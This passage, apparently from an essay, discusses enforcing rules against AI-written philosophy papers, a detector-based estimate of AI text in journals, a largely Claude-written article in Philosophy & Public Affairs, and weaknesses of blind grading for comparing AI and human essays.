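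A rule against AI-written papers would also be hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky, who agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's wording, objects that journals have no public way to verify who wrote a paper and would have to rely on authors' word and editors' hunches. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a detector on 11,954 philosophy papers published since 2021. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) points out that his estimate for 2026 would change with a different detector or threshold. If the estimate is roughly right, researchers can no longer assume that recent papers are purely human work, so they would do better to take their human comparison essays from before 2022.

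One journal has knowingly published an article written mostly by AI. Goldstein, in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, explains that he supplied the thesis and some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited the text, while Claude did the rest. The article appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2026, listing Goldstein as the only author and mentioning Claude in the acknowledgements. The editors knew how he had produced it, and Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, reports that they published it to start a debate about scholarship and disclosure. Their decision therefore doesn't show that referees unaware of Claude's role would have recommended the article on its merits.

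Even when the author's name is hidden, judges may recognise a model's style and mark the essay down, or like its confident wording without realising that AI wrote it. Researchers could ask each judge, after the grading, whether they thought AI had written the essay. If essays that judges took for AI work scored low even when a human had written them, that would suggest the judges' suspicions had lowered the scores.

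Blind grading also misses faults that judges don't have time to find. Schwitzgebel asks how far a reader should trust that an author has the details right. An expert who has worked on a topic for years has usually checked the quotations and considered the obvious alternatives, but a model's essay may look equally careful without that work behind it. Judges who spend an hour on each essay might give both the same mark. The Sanders Prize offers a partial remedy, because the journal *Analytic Philosophy* will publish both winning essays, so specialists can take as long as they like to look for mistakes.
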